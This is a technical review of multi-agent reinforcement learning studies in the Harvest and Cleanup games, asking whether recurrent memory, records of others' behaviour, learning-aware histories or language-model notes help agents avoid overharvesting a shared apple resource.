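# Does Memory Stop Learning Agents from Overharvesting? Evidence from the Harvest and Cleanup Games, and What It Means for AI Systems That Share a Resource

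## The two games and the four kinds of memory

Harvest and Cleanup are computer games in which several artificial agents share one renewable supply of apples. Researchers use them to study a problem also found in fisheries, pastures and groundwater. Each user gains by taking a little more, or by leaving the upkeep to others, but if all of them do so, the resource fails and everyone loses. Such a resource has a stock (the fish in the sea) and a flow (the new fish each year), and the flow depends on the stock. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) explain in economic terms that whoever takes a unit keeps all of the gain, while the damage to the stock falls on every user equally.

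Overharvesting means taking apples faster than they regrow, until some or all of the stock is gone for the rest of the game. Memory could help, since an agent that remembers how one patch died might spare the next. How much it could help depends on what the agent remembers and on the rules of the game.

### Learning by trial and error

Most of these experiments train agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the sum of future rewards. Rewards usually count for a little less with each step of delay. Perolat and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. An episode is one play of the game, from start to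 reset, and training can take thousands of episodes.

The simplest way to train several agents on the same map is to train each one on its own reward alone, which makes it an independent learner. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) state the simplification explicitly in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment and does not reason about how they learn, so their learning affects it only by changing that environment.

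The same paper introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game played over many steps in which behaviour that benefits each agent individually leaves the whole group worse off. Earlier work had relied on matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player chooses once whether to cooperate or defect and a table gives the payoffs. Leibo and colleagues objected that real dilemmas unfold over time, that cooperation comes in degrees, and that people decide with only partial information about one another. They saw cooperation as a property of a whole policy rather than a single action, so an agent has to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to.

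### Harvest

In Harvest, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects, and an empty spot regrows its apple only if other apples remain nearby. Perolat and colleagues built the first version, which they called the commons game. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, kept this rule but changed the numbers. In their version, the chance of regrowth on each step is 0.05 with three or more apples within distance 2, 0.02 with two, and 0.005 with one, so regrowth takes an average of 20, 50 and 200 steps respectively. With none, the chance is 0, and the spot stays empty until the map resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

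If an agent eats one apple from an isolated two-by-two block of four, the remaining three let it regrow at a rate of 0.05 per step. If agents eat two, the block regains only 0.04 apples per step, even though it has twice as many gaps to fill. If they eat three, it regains 0.015 per step. Eating the fourth apple earns the same single point as eating any other, but no apples then grow back in the block for the rest of the episode.

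Why would anyone eat it? A lone agent has no reason to, except near the end of an episode. But as Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, point out, an agent in company that leaves the last apple runs the risk that somebody else takes it. Their paper describes a large suite of multi-agent test games, in which Harvest goes by the name Commons Harvest and thinned patches recover more slowly. The regrowth rules differ enough between versions that results from one do not carry over automatically to another:

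| Apples within distance 2 | First version (2017) | Harvest (2018) | Commons Harvest (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Two other features of the 2018 version matter for memory. Each of the five agents sees only a window of 15 by 15 cells around itself, so much of the map is hidden from it at any moment. Agents can also punish one another with a fining beam. When the beam hits, its user loses 1 and the target loses 50, which is the reward from fifty apples. There is no penalty for a miss. The first version instead had a time-out beam, which removed its target from the game for 25 steps.

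### Cleanup

Cleanup keeps the apples, the window and the fining beam, but makes apple growth depend on the amount of waste in a river. On each step, a new piece of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40 per cent of it, the point of saturation. The apples grow in a separate orchard, at a rate that falls linearly as waste builds up and reaches zero at saturation. A formula in the appendix to the 2018 paper has growth rising with waste, but this must be a mistake, because the main text has it falling and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes it the same way.

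The river starts out saturated with waste, so no agent can eat until one has cleaned. Every agent has a cleaning beam that clears waste within its range, but using it earns no reward. Waste keeps arriving, so one burst of cleaning is not enough. The river is also separate from the orchard, so an agent that goes to clean leaves the apples to those that stay. Later implementations keep most of this design. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) uses the same window and episodes of 1,000 steps, while the Melting Pot version, Clean Up, has seven players and a smaller window of 11 by 11 cells.

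Hughes and colleagues class Harvest as a commons dilemma and Cleanup as a public goods dilemma. An agent cooperates in Harvest by leaving an apple it could have taken, and in Cleanup by giving up some of its own reward to clean the river. Mistakes are harder to undo in Harvest, where a dead patch stays dead until the reset, whereas a polluted river can recover whenever enough agents clean it. Cooperation is also easier for other agents to recognize in Cleanup, because firing a cleaning beam is a distinct act, while an agent that spares an apple may look much like one that is just passing by.

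The games also differ in how many cooperators they need. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied both in *SocialJax*, a faster re-implementation of such games. They found that a single defector on an open Harvest map is enough to hurt everyone else badly, because it eats the last apple in patch after patch. In their version of Clean Up, apples grow once three agents clean, and the other agents can eat without cleaning.

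### Fear, greed and the Schelling diagram

A formal definition makes it possible to check that a game really sets individual against group. Sort policies into those that cooperate and those that defect. In a game with N agents, write C(k) for the average return of an agent that cooperates while k of the others cooperate, and D(k) for the return of an agent that defects in the same company. The conditions that Hughes and colleagues set for a sequential social dilemma then come to this:

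- C(N − 1) > D(0): all agents do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.
- C(N − 1) > C(0): a cooperator does better among cooperators than as the only one among defectors.
- D(k) > C(k) when k is small, which is the fear condition, or when k is large, which is the greed condition, or both.

Fear and greed are names for the shape of the payoffs and imply nothing about feelings. Under fear, defecting pays because too few others cooperate, and a cooperator would be exploited. Under greed, it pays because many others cooperate and there is something to exploit. Three classic two-player games, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give, show the possible combinations:

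| Game | C(1) | C(0) | D(1) | D(0) | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Fear and greed |

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so researchers draw a Schelling diagram instead. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which opens with hockey players who would not individually choose to wear helmets, partly because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage.

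The horizontal axis of the diagram counts how many of the other agents cooperate. One line shows C(k) and another D(k). At each point on the axis, the higher line shows the better choice for one more agent, given what the others are doing. If the defecting line is higher everywhere, self-interest leads to a group with no cooperators. If it is higher on the left and lower on the right, as in Stag Hunt, the group can settle with everyone cooperating or no one. If the pattern is reversed, as in Chicken, some agents cooperate and others free-ride. Many diagrams add a line for the average return of the whole group. The peak of that line is the best the group could do, but the agents' own incentives may well lead to a different outcome.

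Researchers estimate these lines for Harvest and Cleanup by simulation because nobody can derive them by hand. For Harvest, Hughes and colleagues made cooperators by blocking some agents from gathering apples where apples were sparse. For Cleanup, they made defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward. Guo and colleagues used agents trained on a shared reward as cooperators and agents trained on individual rewards as defectors. Their diagrams show fear on the open Harvest map, where cooperating is the better choice as long as everyone else cooperates, and greed in Cleanup. A different pair of cooperator and defector policies might give different lines.

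The diagram's second limitation, which bears directly on memory, is that it fixes each agent as a cooperator or a defector for the whole episode. This leaves out agents that watch the others and respond to them. The Melting Pot suite includes scripted players that practice this kind of conditional cooperation. They clean the river only while at least two others are cleaning, or at least three for the more suspicious players. If an agent with such partners stops cleaning, they may stop too.

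Hughes and colleagues also call both games intertemporal, because defecting is always the better choice over the next few steps. The harm comes later, when the patch thins out or the river fills, and a learning agent has to connect it with actions it took long before.

### Measuring how a group fares

One agent's score is a poor indicator of the state of the commons, so researchers measure the group as a whole. Perolat and colleagues introduced the metrics that most of the studies below use.

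Collective return is the total reward of all agents in an episode, though some papers divide this total by the number of steps. Fines reduce it, so a group can eat many apples and still have a low collective return. Hughes and colleagues therefore also report the number of apples eaten.

Equality comes from the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality. If agent i has return Rᵢ, then

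E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

The value is 1 when all returns are the same. When one agent out of five takes everything, it is 0.2.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that eats at a steady pace throughout a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, while one that eats steadily but strips the map by step 200 scores about 100. Sustainability does not measure how much agents collect. A group that did nothing for most of the episode and then picked a handful of apples would score very high, so the measure is informative only alongside collective return. For Cleanup, researchers also count the waste that agents clear.

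### What an agent can remember

The natural baseline is a feed-forward agent, whose action depends only on what it observes now. Training changes its network's weights over many episodes, so the weights loosely retain information from past episodes. But once training stops, the same observation always gives the same odds of each action, whatever happened a moment earlier. "Memory" here means something beyond the trained weights, and experiments have tried four forms of it.

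No form of memory changes the game's payoffs. If defecting earns more reward, an agent with perfect recall still earns more by defecting, unless its memory corrects a mistake about its own interest or changes how the other agents treat it. The four kinds of memory differ in which of these two effects they could have.

**Recurrent state within an episode.** At each step, a recurrent agent's network takes in the current view and a list of numbers it produced on the previous step, then produces an updated list for the next step. The two common designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both use gates, which are values between 0 and 1, computed at every step, that set how much of the old list to keep and how much new information to write. An LSTM also keeps a separate internal store, with another gate that sets how much of it to pass on, while a GRU uses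 a single list and fewer gates. Training determines what the list holds. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), for example, an agent that saw one video-game frame at a time could use an LSTM to detect an object's speed, which no single frame shows.

Recurrent state could make up for an agent's narrow view in the apple games. An agent at the river might remember how full the orchard was when it left, and an agent between two patches might remember which one was down to its last apple. This state is normally blank at the start of each episode.

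**A record of what others did** includes who cleaned, who stripped a patch, and who fined whom. It could solve the problem of exploitation, because an agent with such a record can cooperate with those who cooperate and stop when they stop. A recurrent state might come to hold this information, but that isn't guaranteed, and a designer can instead supply the record directly. Hughes and colleagues did something similar in their work on inequity aversion, a built-in dislike of unequal rewards. They let each agent see a fading running total of every player's reward, which doesn't record the actions behind those rewards.

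A record of individuals is also useless if agents cannot tell one another apart. In the first version of Harvest, every agent saw itself in blue and its opponents in red, so it could not use colour to identify which opponent had ruined a patch.

**A history long enough to show others learning.** The other agents' policies stay roughly fixed within one episode but change over many, because those agents are also learning, partly from how this agent treated them. An independent learner observes only that its environment has changed. An agent whose history covers the change could in principle work out that its own behavior helped cause it, and choose its current actions based on what the others will learn from them. A learning-aware agent is trained to take this influence into account. Its memory has to persist between episodes because the change happens across them.

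**Written notes between rounds.** Some newer experiments replace the trained network with a language-model agent, a large language model that chooses the actions and stores its memory as text. Its weights stay fixed during play, so it can only carry lessons from one round to the next in writing. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on harder variants of both games, in which they must also discover hidden rules. An episode consists of five trials of at most 400 steps on the same map. The software keeps a factual record of each agent's experience and sends it to the model at each step, along with the agent's recent moves and what it has seen other agents do. The model keeps free-form notes as it plays and rewrites them as a short list of lessons when a trial ends. Only these lessons, the evidence about the rules and the summaries of earlier trials pass to the next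 trial.

Notes could solve the problem of slow learning. A trained agent may need many ruined episodes before its weights reflect the danger of taking the last apple, whereas a language model could write down the warning after one. It could also write down a wrong conclusion and carry it forward. The agents in this set-up cannot talk to each other or read each other's prompts, so all five might decide to hold back based on the same evidence without knowing that the others had done so.

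## Why agents without memory overharvest

Memory can reduce overharvesting only if forgetting is part of the cause. We can check this with an experiment by Perolat and colleagues, whose agents had no memory. In the first version of Harvest, these agents learned to deplete the resource and then, much later, to sustain it.

### Twelve agents on an open map

The researchers placed twelve independent learners on a large open map. Each agent saw only the current frame, which reached 20 cells ahead and 10 to either side. It could step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire the time-out beam. A hit did not directly reward or penalize either agent, but the target lost 25 steps of eating and the shooter lost the time it had spent chasing and aiming.

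The agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much discounted reward will follow each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when the algorithm picks a random action so that the agent keeps trying alternatives. The share of actions picked at random fell from 100% at the start of training to 10%.

Training went through three phases. In the first, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, apples stayed plentiful because the agents were bad at collecting them. The agents wandered at random and ate any apples they found, yet the group's harvest was close to the highest it would reach. Over about 900 episodes, they learned to head for dense patches of apples. They also stopped firing the beam, which had earned them no reward.

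The harvest then collapsed in the tragedy phase, which began at about episode 900. The agents found apples so quickly that patches had no time to recover. At the height of this phase, the map was bare by about step 500 of an episode, and no apples could grow back until the map reset. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500, as agents learned to fire at each other. They first learned to fire when apples were scarce, because an agent could then gain by removing a rival that would otherwise have eaten the next apple. Later they also fired when apples were plentiful. As the firing spread, the harvest rose until it slightly exceeded its original level. Perolat and colleagues call this phase maturity, but the main change was that fewer agents were eating at any one time. For instance,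 if each agent lasted 25 steps on average before a beam hit it, half of the twelve would be absent at any moment.

Later papers differ in how they describe this phase. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as a move to more sustainable harvesting strategies. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes it to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. A further run by Perolat and colleagues favors the second reading. When they removed the beam, agents frequently emptied the map before the end of the episode, and sustainability was considerably lower.

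### Territory and its price

Besides reducing the number of harvesters, exclusion can give an agent a reason to conserve, because an agent with sole access to part of the map would suffer the whole loss from depleting it. To test whether an agent would learn this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others out and harvested there sustainably. The other eleven depleted the rest of the map, and the agent with the beam generally collected more than they did. The researchers note that fishing communities have also developed territorial solutions.

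They then gave every agent the beam again and varied the walls. One map had enclosed regions with a single entrance each. Another had the same layout but a richer region in one corner, a third had two extra entrances per region, and a fourth had no interior walls. Incomes were less equal where regions had only one entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the rewards for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up on the basic single-entrance map, but not on the one with the richer corner. On the maps with extra entrances or no interior walls, where it was harder to keep others out, an early lead gave no lasting advantage.

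The fighting is also a social dilemma. After 3,000 episodes on the open map, an agent earned more by firing the beam than by not firing it, whatever the others did, so self-interest led every agent to fire. Yet the average return would have been highest with seven agents not firing.

This recovery does not appear under every training method. Caftory and colleagues reproduced it with deep Q-learning, in a single run. But when they used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a newer and now more common algorithm, the agents stripped the map and never recovered, even after prolonged training and with different settings. Guo and colleagues' result on a walled map also suggests that agents can fail to learn to defend territory even when walls and a beam make it possible. Their PPO agents, each rewarded for its own apples, could defend two rooms with one entrance each, but their return was 71, hardly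 better than the 67 on the open map.

### One agent alone

A control run by Perolat and colleagues suggests that an agent can learn restraint even if it sees only the current frame. They trained a single agent by itself, also without memory, and its returns rose steadily until it had nearly learned the best possible harvesting route. It left enough apples standing for the patches to regrow.

An agent about to eat an apple can see most or all of the cells that determine its regrowth, so it can recognize the last apple in a patch without memory. It only needs to have learned, over many episodes, that eating such an apple is a bad idea.

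The control has limits. Perolat and colleagues used a smaller map, where the agent's window covered more of the area, so there was less to remember. The agent could still fail on this map, since one moving at random would sometimes eat every apple. A more serious limitation is that removing the other eleven agents changes several things at once. Besides having nobody to race, the lone agent has nobody to predict, and its surroundings don't change as others learn. The experiment therefore shows that a memoryless agent can learn restraint when it has the resource to itself, but not that it could do so among other agents, even if it had every reason to.

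A comparison by Guo and colleagues fills much of this gap. They kept seven agents on the same open map and changed only the reward. The return was 67 when each agent was rewarded for its own apples and 420 when all seven received the group's total as a common reward. In both cases, the agents had convolutional networks, which process the current view, and had to cope with one another and with the hidden parts of the map. A common reward even makes learning harder in one respect, because it obscures which agent's action earned the reward. The agents were therefore capable of restraint but had no reason for it when they were rewarded individually.

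Willis and colleagues varied the number of agents in Commons Harvest. A single agent did best. Groups of two to four maintained good outcomes in all five training runs, but agents in larger groups had an incentive to overconsume and could end up eating everything. All agents share the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent's share shrinks as the group grows.

### The arithmetic of one patch

A small illustrative calculation shows where the incentive changes. It uses the isolated two-by-two block from the account of Harvest above and the regrowth rule of Hughes and colleagues. It assumes that the agents always leave a fixed number of apples standing and eat any further apple as soon as it grows. Over 1,000 steps, the block yields about 50 apples if they leave three standing, 40 if they leave two and 15 if they leave one, compared with 4 if they strip it.

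Later apples count for less, however. At a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent flow of one apple per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 apples now. Three standing apples produce 0.05 apples per step, so their flow is worth 5 apples now.

Now let an agent find three apples standing and choose how many to leave. Its total is whatever it eats at once plus the value of its part of the later flow. A sole owner gets the whole flow, while each of two equal sharers gets half:

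| Apples left standing | Value of the later flow | Total for a sole owner | Total for one of two sharers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The owner leaves all three apples, because that gets it 5, while stripping the block gets it 3. Eating one and leaving the other two would work equally well, but eating more would lower its payoff. Even if the other sharer reliably holds back, a sharer gets more from taking all three apples (3) than from leaving them (2.5). If the other sharer is about to strip the block, holding back gets nothing, while stripping it too gets about 1.5. These payoffs have the same order as those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the sharer has both fear and greed as reasons to defect.

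Memory changes this sum only if the other agent's future behavior depends on what has happened. Suppose the two agents share a second block in the same state, and the other agent would respond to the loss of the first block by stripping the second. An agent that takes the three apples then gains 0.5 at the first block and loses 2.5 at the second.

The calculation also depends on the discount factor. At 0.995, the flow from three standing apples is worth 10, so a sharer's half is worth 5, more than the 3 it could take now. The agent no longer has a greed motive to strip the block, but it still has a fear motive, because the other agent might strip it. With twelve equal sharers, the discount factor would have to exceed about 0.9986 for restraint to be worth more than taking the apples now, even if all the others held back. Researchers, however, report collective return without discounting,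 and half of the flow over an undiscounted episode comes to 25 apples. Stripping the block can therefore be the better choice under the discounted return that an agent trained at 0.99 learns from, but a poor one under the return that researchers report.

Two agents may do better in an actual game than in the calculation, as the small groups in Willis and colleagues' study did. This may be partly because a whole map has many patches, so a few agents don't have to use the same one. Their version of the game also used different regrowth rates.

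### Does patience solve it?

If a higher discount factor makes restraint pay, one might simply train more patient agents. Some models support this. In simulations of people sharing a resource, *Human Adaptive Behavior in Common Pool Resource Systems* describes an early collapse when users give no weight to the future. More weight on the future slows the overuse or even reverses it. Cooperation still erodes near the end, when there is no later harvest left to protect. (A Harvest agent that sees only the current frame has no clock, so it cannot save its stripping for the last few steps.)

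*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) analyses a group that risks a collapse such as catastrophic climate change. If the collapse is severe and distant enough, sufficient concern for the future turns the tragedy of the commons into a coordination problem, in which each member does better by cooperating as long as enough others do. Such concern can even make cooperation the better choice regardless of what others do. But the paper identifies conditions under which strong concern for the future doesn't remove the tragedy.

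Patience can even make agents more aggressive. Leibo and colleagues tested this in Gathering, an earlier game in which two agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam. Agents that discounted the future less defected more readily. A plausible reason is that an attack takes time now but brings more apples later, while the rival is gone, so an agent that gives more weight to later rewards has more reason to attack. In Harvest, a patient agent can also protect its future apples in two ways: it can leave some unpicked or drive the other agents away. The twelve agents in Perolat and colleagues' study learned to drive others away.

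### When the resource itself carries the message

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that several agents can cooperate without a changed reward or a memory of what others did. In their game, each of two players can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit, which is large (b_A) while the shared environment is productive and small (b_B) while it is degraded. Any defection degrades the environment for the next round, and mutual cooperation maintains or restores it. The players see the current state of the environment but have no record of each other's behavior.

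For self-interested learners, always cooperating is stable in this game if

γ > c / (b_A − b_B),

where γ is the discount factor. To see why, suppose both players normally cooperate and one defects once. It saves c now. In the next round it receives b_B instead of b_A, after which mutual cooperation has restored the environment. The loss is therefore b_A − b_B, discounted by one round, and defecting doesn't pay if γ(b_A − b_B) is greater than c. With a cost of 1 and benefits of 3 and 1, any discount factor above 0.5 is enough.

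In the two-player game, the current state depends on past behavior, so a player can respond to what happened without remembering it. A thinned patch in Harvest is also evidence of past behavior, but it is much weaker evidence because the patch does not show who ate there and each agent sees only the patches in its window. The loss from overharvesting in Harvest also arrives slowly, and it lasts for the rest of the episode if a patch dies. In the two-player game, the whole penalty arrives in the next round and both players can undo the damage.

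Group size weakens this effect, too. Geng and colleagues extend the model to a public goods game, where contributions grow by a factor r and all k members then share the result equally. The factor is r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded one, and each defector makes degradation more likely. When the gap between the two factors is large enough, cooperation is stable only if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

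With factors of 4 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on group size is 5.98, so at most five members can sustain cooperation. These numbers don't apply to Harvest, but Willis and colleagues also found that cooperation was harder to sustain when they added agents.

### Failures of information

An agent may also overharvest a resource that it has good reason to protect. Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, asked 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, to manage a simulated fish stock. Each had exclusive rights to the stock, so none had to compete for fish. They still built 60 per cent too much fishing capacity on average and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. Moxnes's likely explanation is that they misperceived feedback, meaning that they misjudged how their actions would affect the system over time.

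Better information can help with a failure like this, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments* (2021) models a shared resource whose users either react to present conditions or forecast future ones. When nobody forecasts, use of the resource swings back and forth, which leaves the users worse off than an ordinary tragedy of the commons would. Forecasting can stop the swings, but it doesn't fully resolve the underlying tragedy, and the paper concludes that other mechanisms are needed to do that.

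In Harvest, too, memory of an earlier visit could correct an agent's mistakes about a patch it cannot see. But even with perfect information about the whole map, an agent sharing the four-cell patch would still earn 3 by taking the apples and 2.5 by leaving them.

### Better learning and late lessons

Apples were therefore plentiful at the start of training because the agents of Perolat and colleagues had not yet learned to find them efficiently, not because the agents were cooperating. Each improvement helped the agent that made it, at least for the moment, but put more pressure on the patches. Once all twelve had improved, they collected fewer apples in total than before, even though each was more skilled.

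Geng and colleagues found that poor learning can look like cooperation in a simpler game, too. When two players meet only once and can each give up c to give the other b, defecting always earns more. Yet learners that start with optimistic estimates and explore too little can settle into cooperating most of the time. This happens only when the share of random actions is below 1 − √(c/b), which is one half if c is a quarter of b.

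A larger network can make an agent defect more or less, depending on the game. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger networks defected more, because defecting was the more complex behavior to learn. In Wolfpack, a hunting game in which cooperation requires coordination, larger networks led to less defection. Extra capacity helps an agent learn behavior that is both difficult and rewarding, which in an unmodified Harvest game often means getting to the apples before anyone else.

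Agents sometimes fail to learn restraint even when it would benefit them. Hughes and colleagues call this problem temporal credit assignment and distinguish it from the problem of collective action. Neither animals nor learning algorithms reliably link an action to its delayed consequences.

A sole owner of the four-cell block should leave the last apple alone, because eating it gains 1 and gives up a flow worth 1.5. This is hard to learn because the gain is immediate and certain, while a block with one apple left regrows another only about once every 67 steps. In that time the agent takes dozens of other actions, any of which might seem to explain what happens next. The loss is also hard to detect, because it consists of apples that never appear.

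Deep Q-learning moves its estimate for each action toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next observation. After the agent eats the last apple in a patch, the next observation shows bare ground. The estimate for eating that apple will fall only once the network has learned that bare ground is worth little. If there is a full patch a short walk away, the estimated value of bare ground will not be so low.

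Hughes and colleagues gave some Harvest agents an extra negative reward whenever their recent income fell behind that of others. This led these agents to fine overharvesters immediately, and the group then harvested more sustainably. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the extra reward.

In a group, agents may never have the experience they would need to learn restraint. Early in training, apples are plentiful and restraint makes little visible difference. After the collapse, an agent that leaves an apple usually loses it to another agent. Caftory and colleagues suggest that this is why their PPO agents never recovered. PPO learns only from games played with the current policy, so once every agent is greedy, it has only greedy play to learn from. Deep Q-learning stores earlier experience and trains on it repeatedly, which may preserve some information from before the collapse.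 The training algorithm uses this stored experience, but the agent can't consult it during play.

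## What recurrent memory changes within a game

In Harvest and Cleanup, agents see only a small part of the map at a time. A recurrent network could make up for this because it carries a list of numbers from step to step. Most studies that use recurrent networks give one to every agent and report how the group fares. These studies can show that memory is not enough, but not whether it helps, because they have no agents without it for comparison. Only a few studies are ablations, which train the same kind of agent with and without recurrence.

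### What the state can hold

A game is partially observable if an agent's current view leaves out something that matters for its next decision. The whole sequence of past views and actions would tell the agent more, but that sequence grows with every step. A recurrent network condenses it into a list of fixed length. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, give the rule by which a GRU updates its list:

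hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the list from the previous step, h̃ₜ is a proposed replacement that the network computes from the current view and the old list, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gate zₜ sets how much of each entry to replace. If the gate for an entry stays at 0.01, about 37% of the stored value remains after 100 steps. At 0.1, almost nothing remains. The network recomputes its gates on every step, so it can keep an entry for a long time and overwrite it when the agent sees something new.

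A Harvest agent could use such entries to roughly remember where a thin patch was and go elsewhere while the patch recovers. It could also remember that another agent was just beyond the edge of the window a moment ago.

In Cleanup, an agent in the orchard could remember an estimate of the waste in the river. At 0.5 new pieces per step, it should expect about 20 more pieces after 40 steps if nobody has cleaned. It could also infer the state of the river without going there, from how often new apples appear. This takes memory because a single view shows how many apples there are, not how fast they are growing.

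However, the recurrent state holds only what the agent has observed. If another agent eats the last apple in a distant patch, the first agent's memory of that patch will be out of date.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) provides some evidence that a GRU can store such facts, using a simpler messaging task. Each agent saw a fact about itself only on the first of ten steps. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact off the network's list of numbers, recovered that fact perfectly on all ten steps. For the corresponding fact about the other agent, the probe began at chance, about one in three, and was almost always right after two rounds of messages. However, ten steps is much shorter than a 1,000-step episode.

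### How a network learns to use its memory

To train a recurrent network, the algorithm works backwards from an outcome through the steps that led to it. It adjusts the weights that determined what the network stored as well as those that determined how the agent acted. Researchers usually limit how many steps back the algorithm goes, to save computing resources. The network can retain information for longer than that during play, but training can't directly improve what it stores for use beyond that limit.

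Wang and colleagues' results suggest that storing information may be the easier part. They left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. These agents could recall information over hundreds of steps. On most tasks they did about as well as agents with a fully trained memory, even though they had fewer than half as many trainable weights. But earlier agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at some counting tasks, and counting the apples left in a patch is a similar problem.

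An agent whose memory works may also have no reason to use it. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), agents that learned together could succeed through conventions that made little use of what they had observed. The researchers then paired a learner with two fixed partners, each repeating its own cycle of actions from a random starting point, so the learner had to work out where each partner was in its cycle. Recurrent agents did so and outperformed memoryless ones, and their actions depended much more on what they had seen.

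### Groups with memory that still did badly

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents on Cleanup and Harvest. Every network contained a 128-unit LSTM. The baseline agents learned from their own rewards with A3C, an older algorithm that, like PPO, trains a policy together with an estimate of future reward. Their memory did not lead them to cooperate. The groups scored 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest, far below other groups with LSTMs that were trained on a modified reward.

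The change was to pay agents for affecting what others do. Agent k's reward became

rₖ = α eₖ + β cₖ, where cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

Here eₖ is the ordinary reward from the game, cₖ is the influence reward, and α and β are weights. The sum runs over the other agents. For each agent j, p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) gives the probabilities of j's possible actions, given j's situation and what agent k actually did, while p(aⱼ | sⱼ) averages those probabilities over everything k might have done instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In the full calculation, j's situation includes its LSTM state, since j's reaction depends on its memory as well as its view.

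For example, suppose agent j heads for the orchard with probability 0.8 if agent k moves and 0.2 if k stays still, and k moves half the time. The average probability is then 0.5. If k moves, its influence reward is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If k's action had no effect on j's, the reward would be 0.

Jaques and colleagues tried three versions. In the basic one, the training program read the other agents' policies directly, and only some of the agents received the reward. In another version, agents sent one another symbols and earned the reward when a symbol changed what a listener did. In the last, each agent trained a second LSTM to predict the others' next actions and used it to estimate its own influence. The final collective returns were:

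| Agents, all with an LSTM | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Basic influence reward | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through a model of the others | 392 | 588 |

The influence reward works best if agents attend to one another, so the baseline agents may have lacked information rather than a reason to cooperate. Jaques and colleagues addressed this by testing agents that had a memory and could always see what all the others were doing, even outside the window, but received no influence reward. These agents did better than the baseline, but the influence reward eventually produced significantly higher returns in both games. In Harvest, the researchers judged the influence reward essential for any meaningful learning.

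Predicting the others' actions without a reward for influence also helped, but less than the influence reward did. In a separate test, the researchers trained each agent on the others' rewards as well as its own, which raised the collective return in both games. The networks were evidently capable of better behavior than the baseline agents learned.

A recording of one Cleanup group suggests that the LSTM could not supply current information about apples outside an agent's view. One agent, the influencer, was the only one that received the influence reward. It learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple and otherwise to stand still. When it moved, a second agent could tell that there was an apple beyond its own field of view. At another moment, an agent that had been cleaning the river couldn't see whether any apples had grown, and the influencer's stillness showed that they had not.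 The cleaning agent could not have learned this from its memory of the orchard, because the orchard might have changed since it left.

These scores come from the best settings for each method, with five training runs each. Jaques and colleagues reasonably left out any Harvest run in which one agent had failed to learn to collect apples. Such runs score very well because one fewer agent depletes the patches. Jaques and colleagues also warn that an agent might influence others in ways that don't help the group, so the reward may not produce cooperation in every game.

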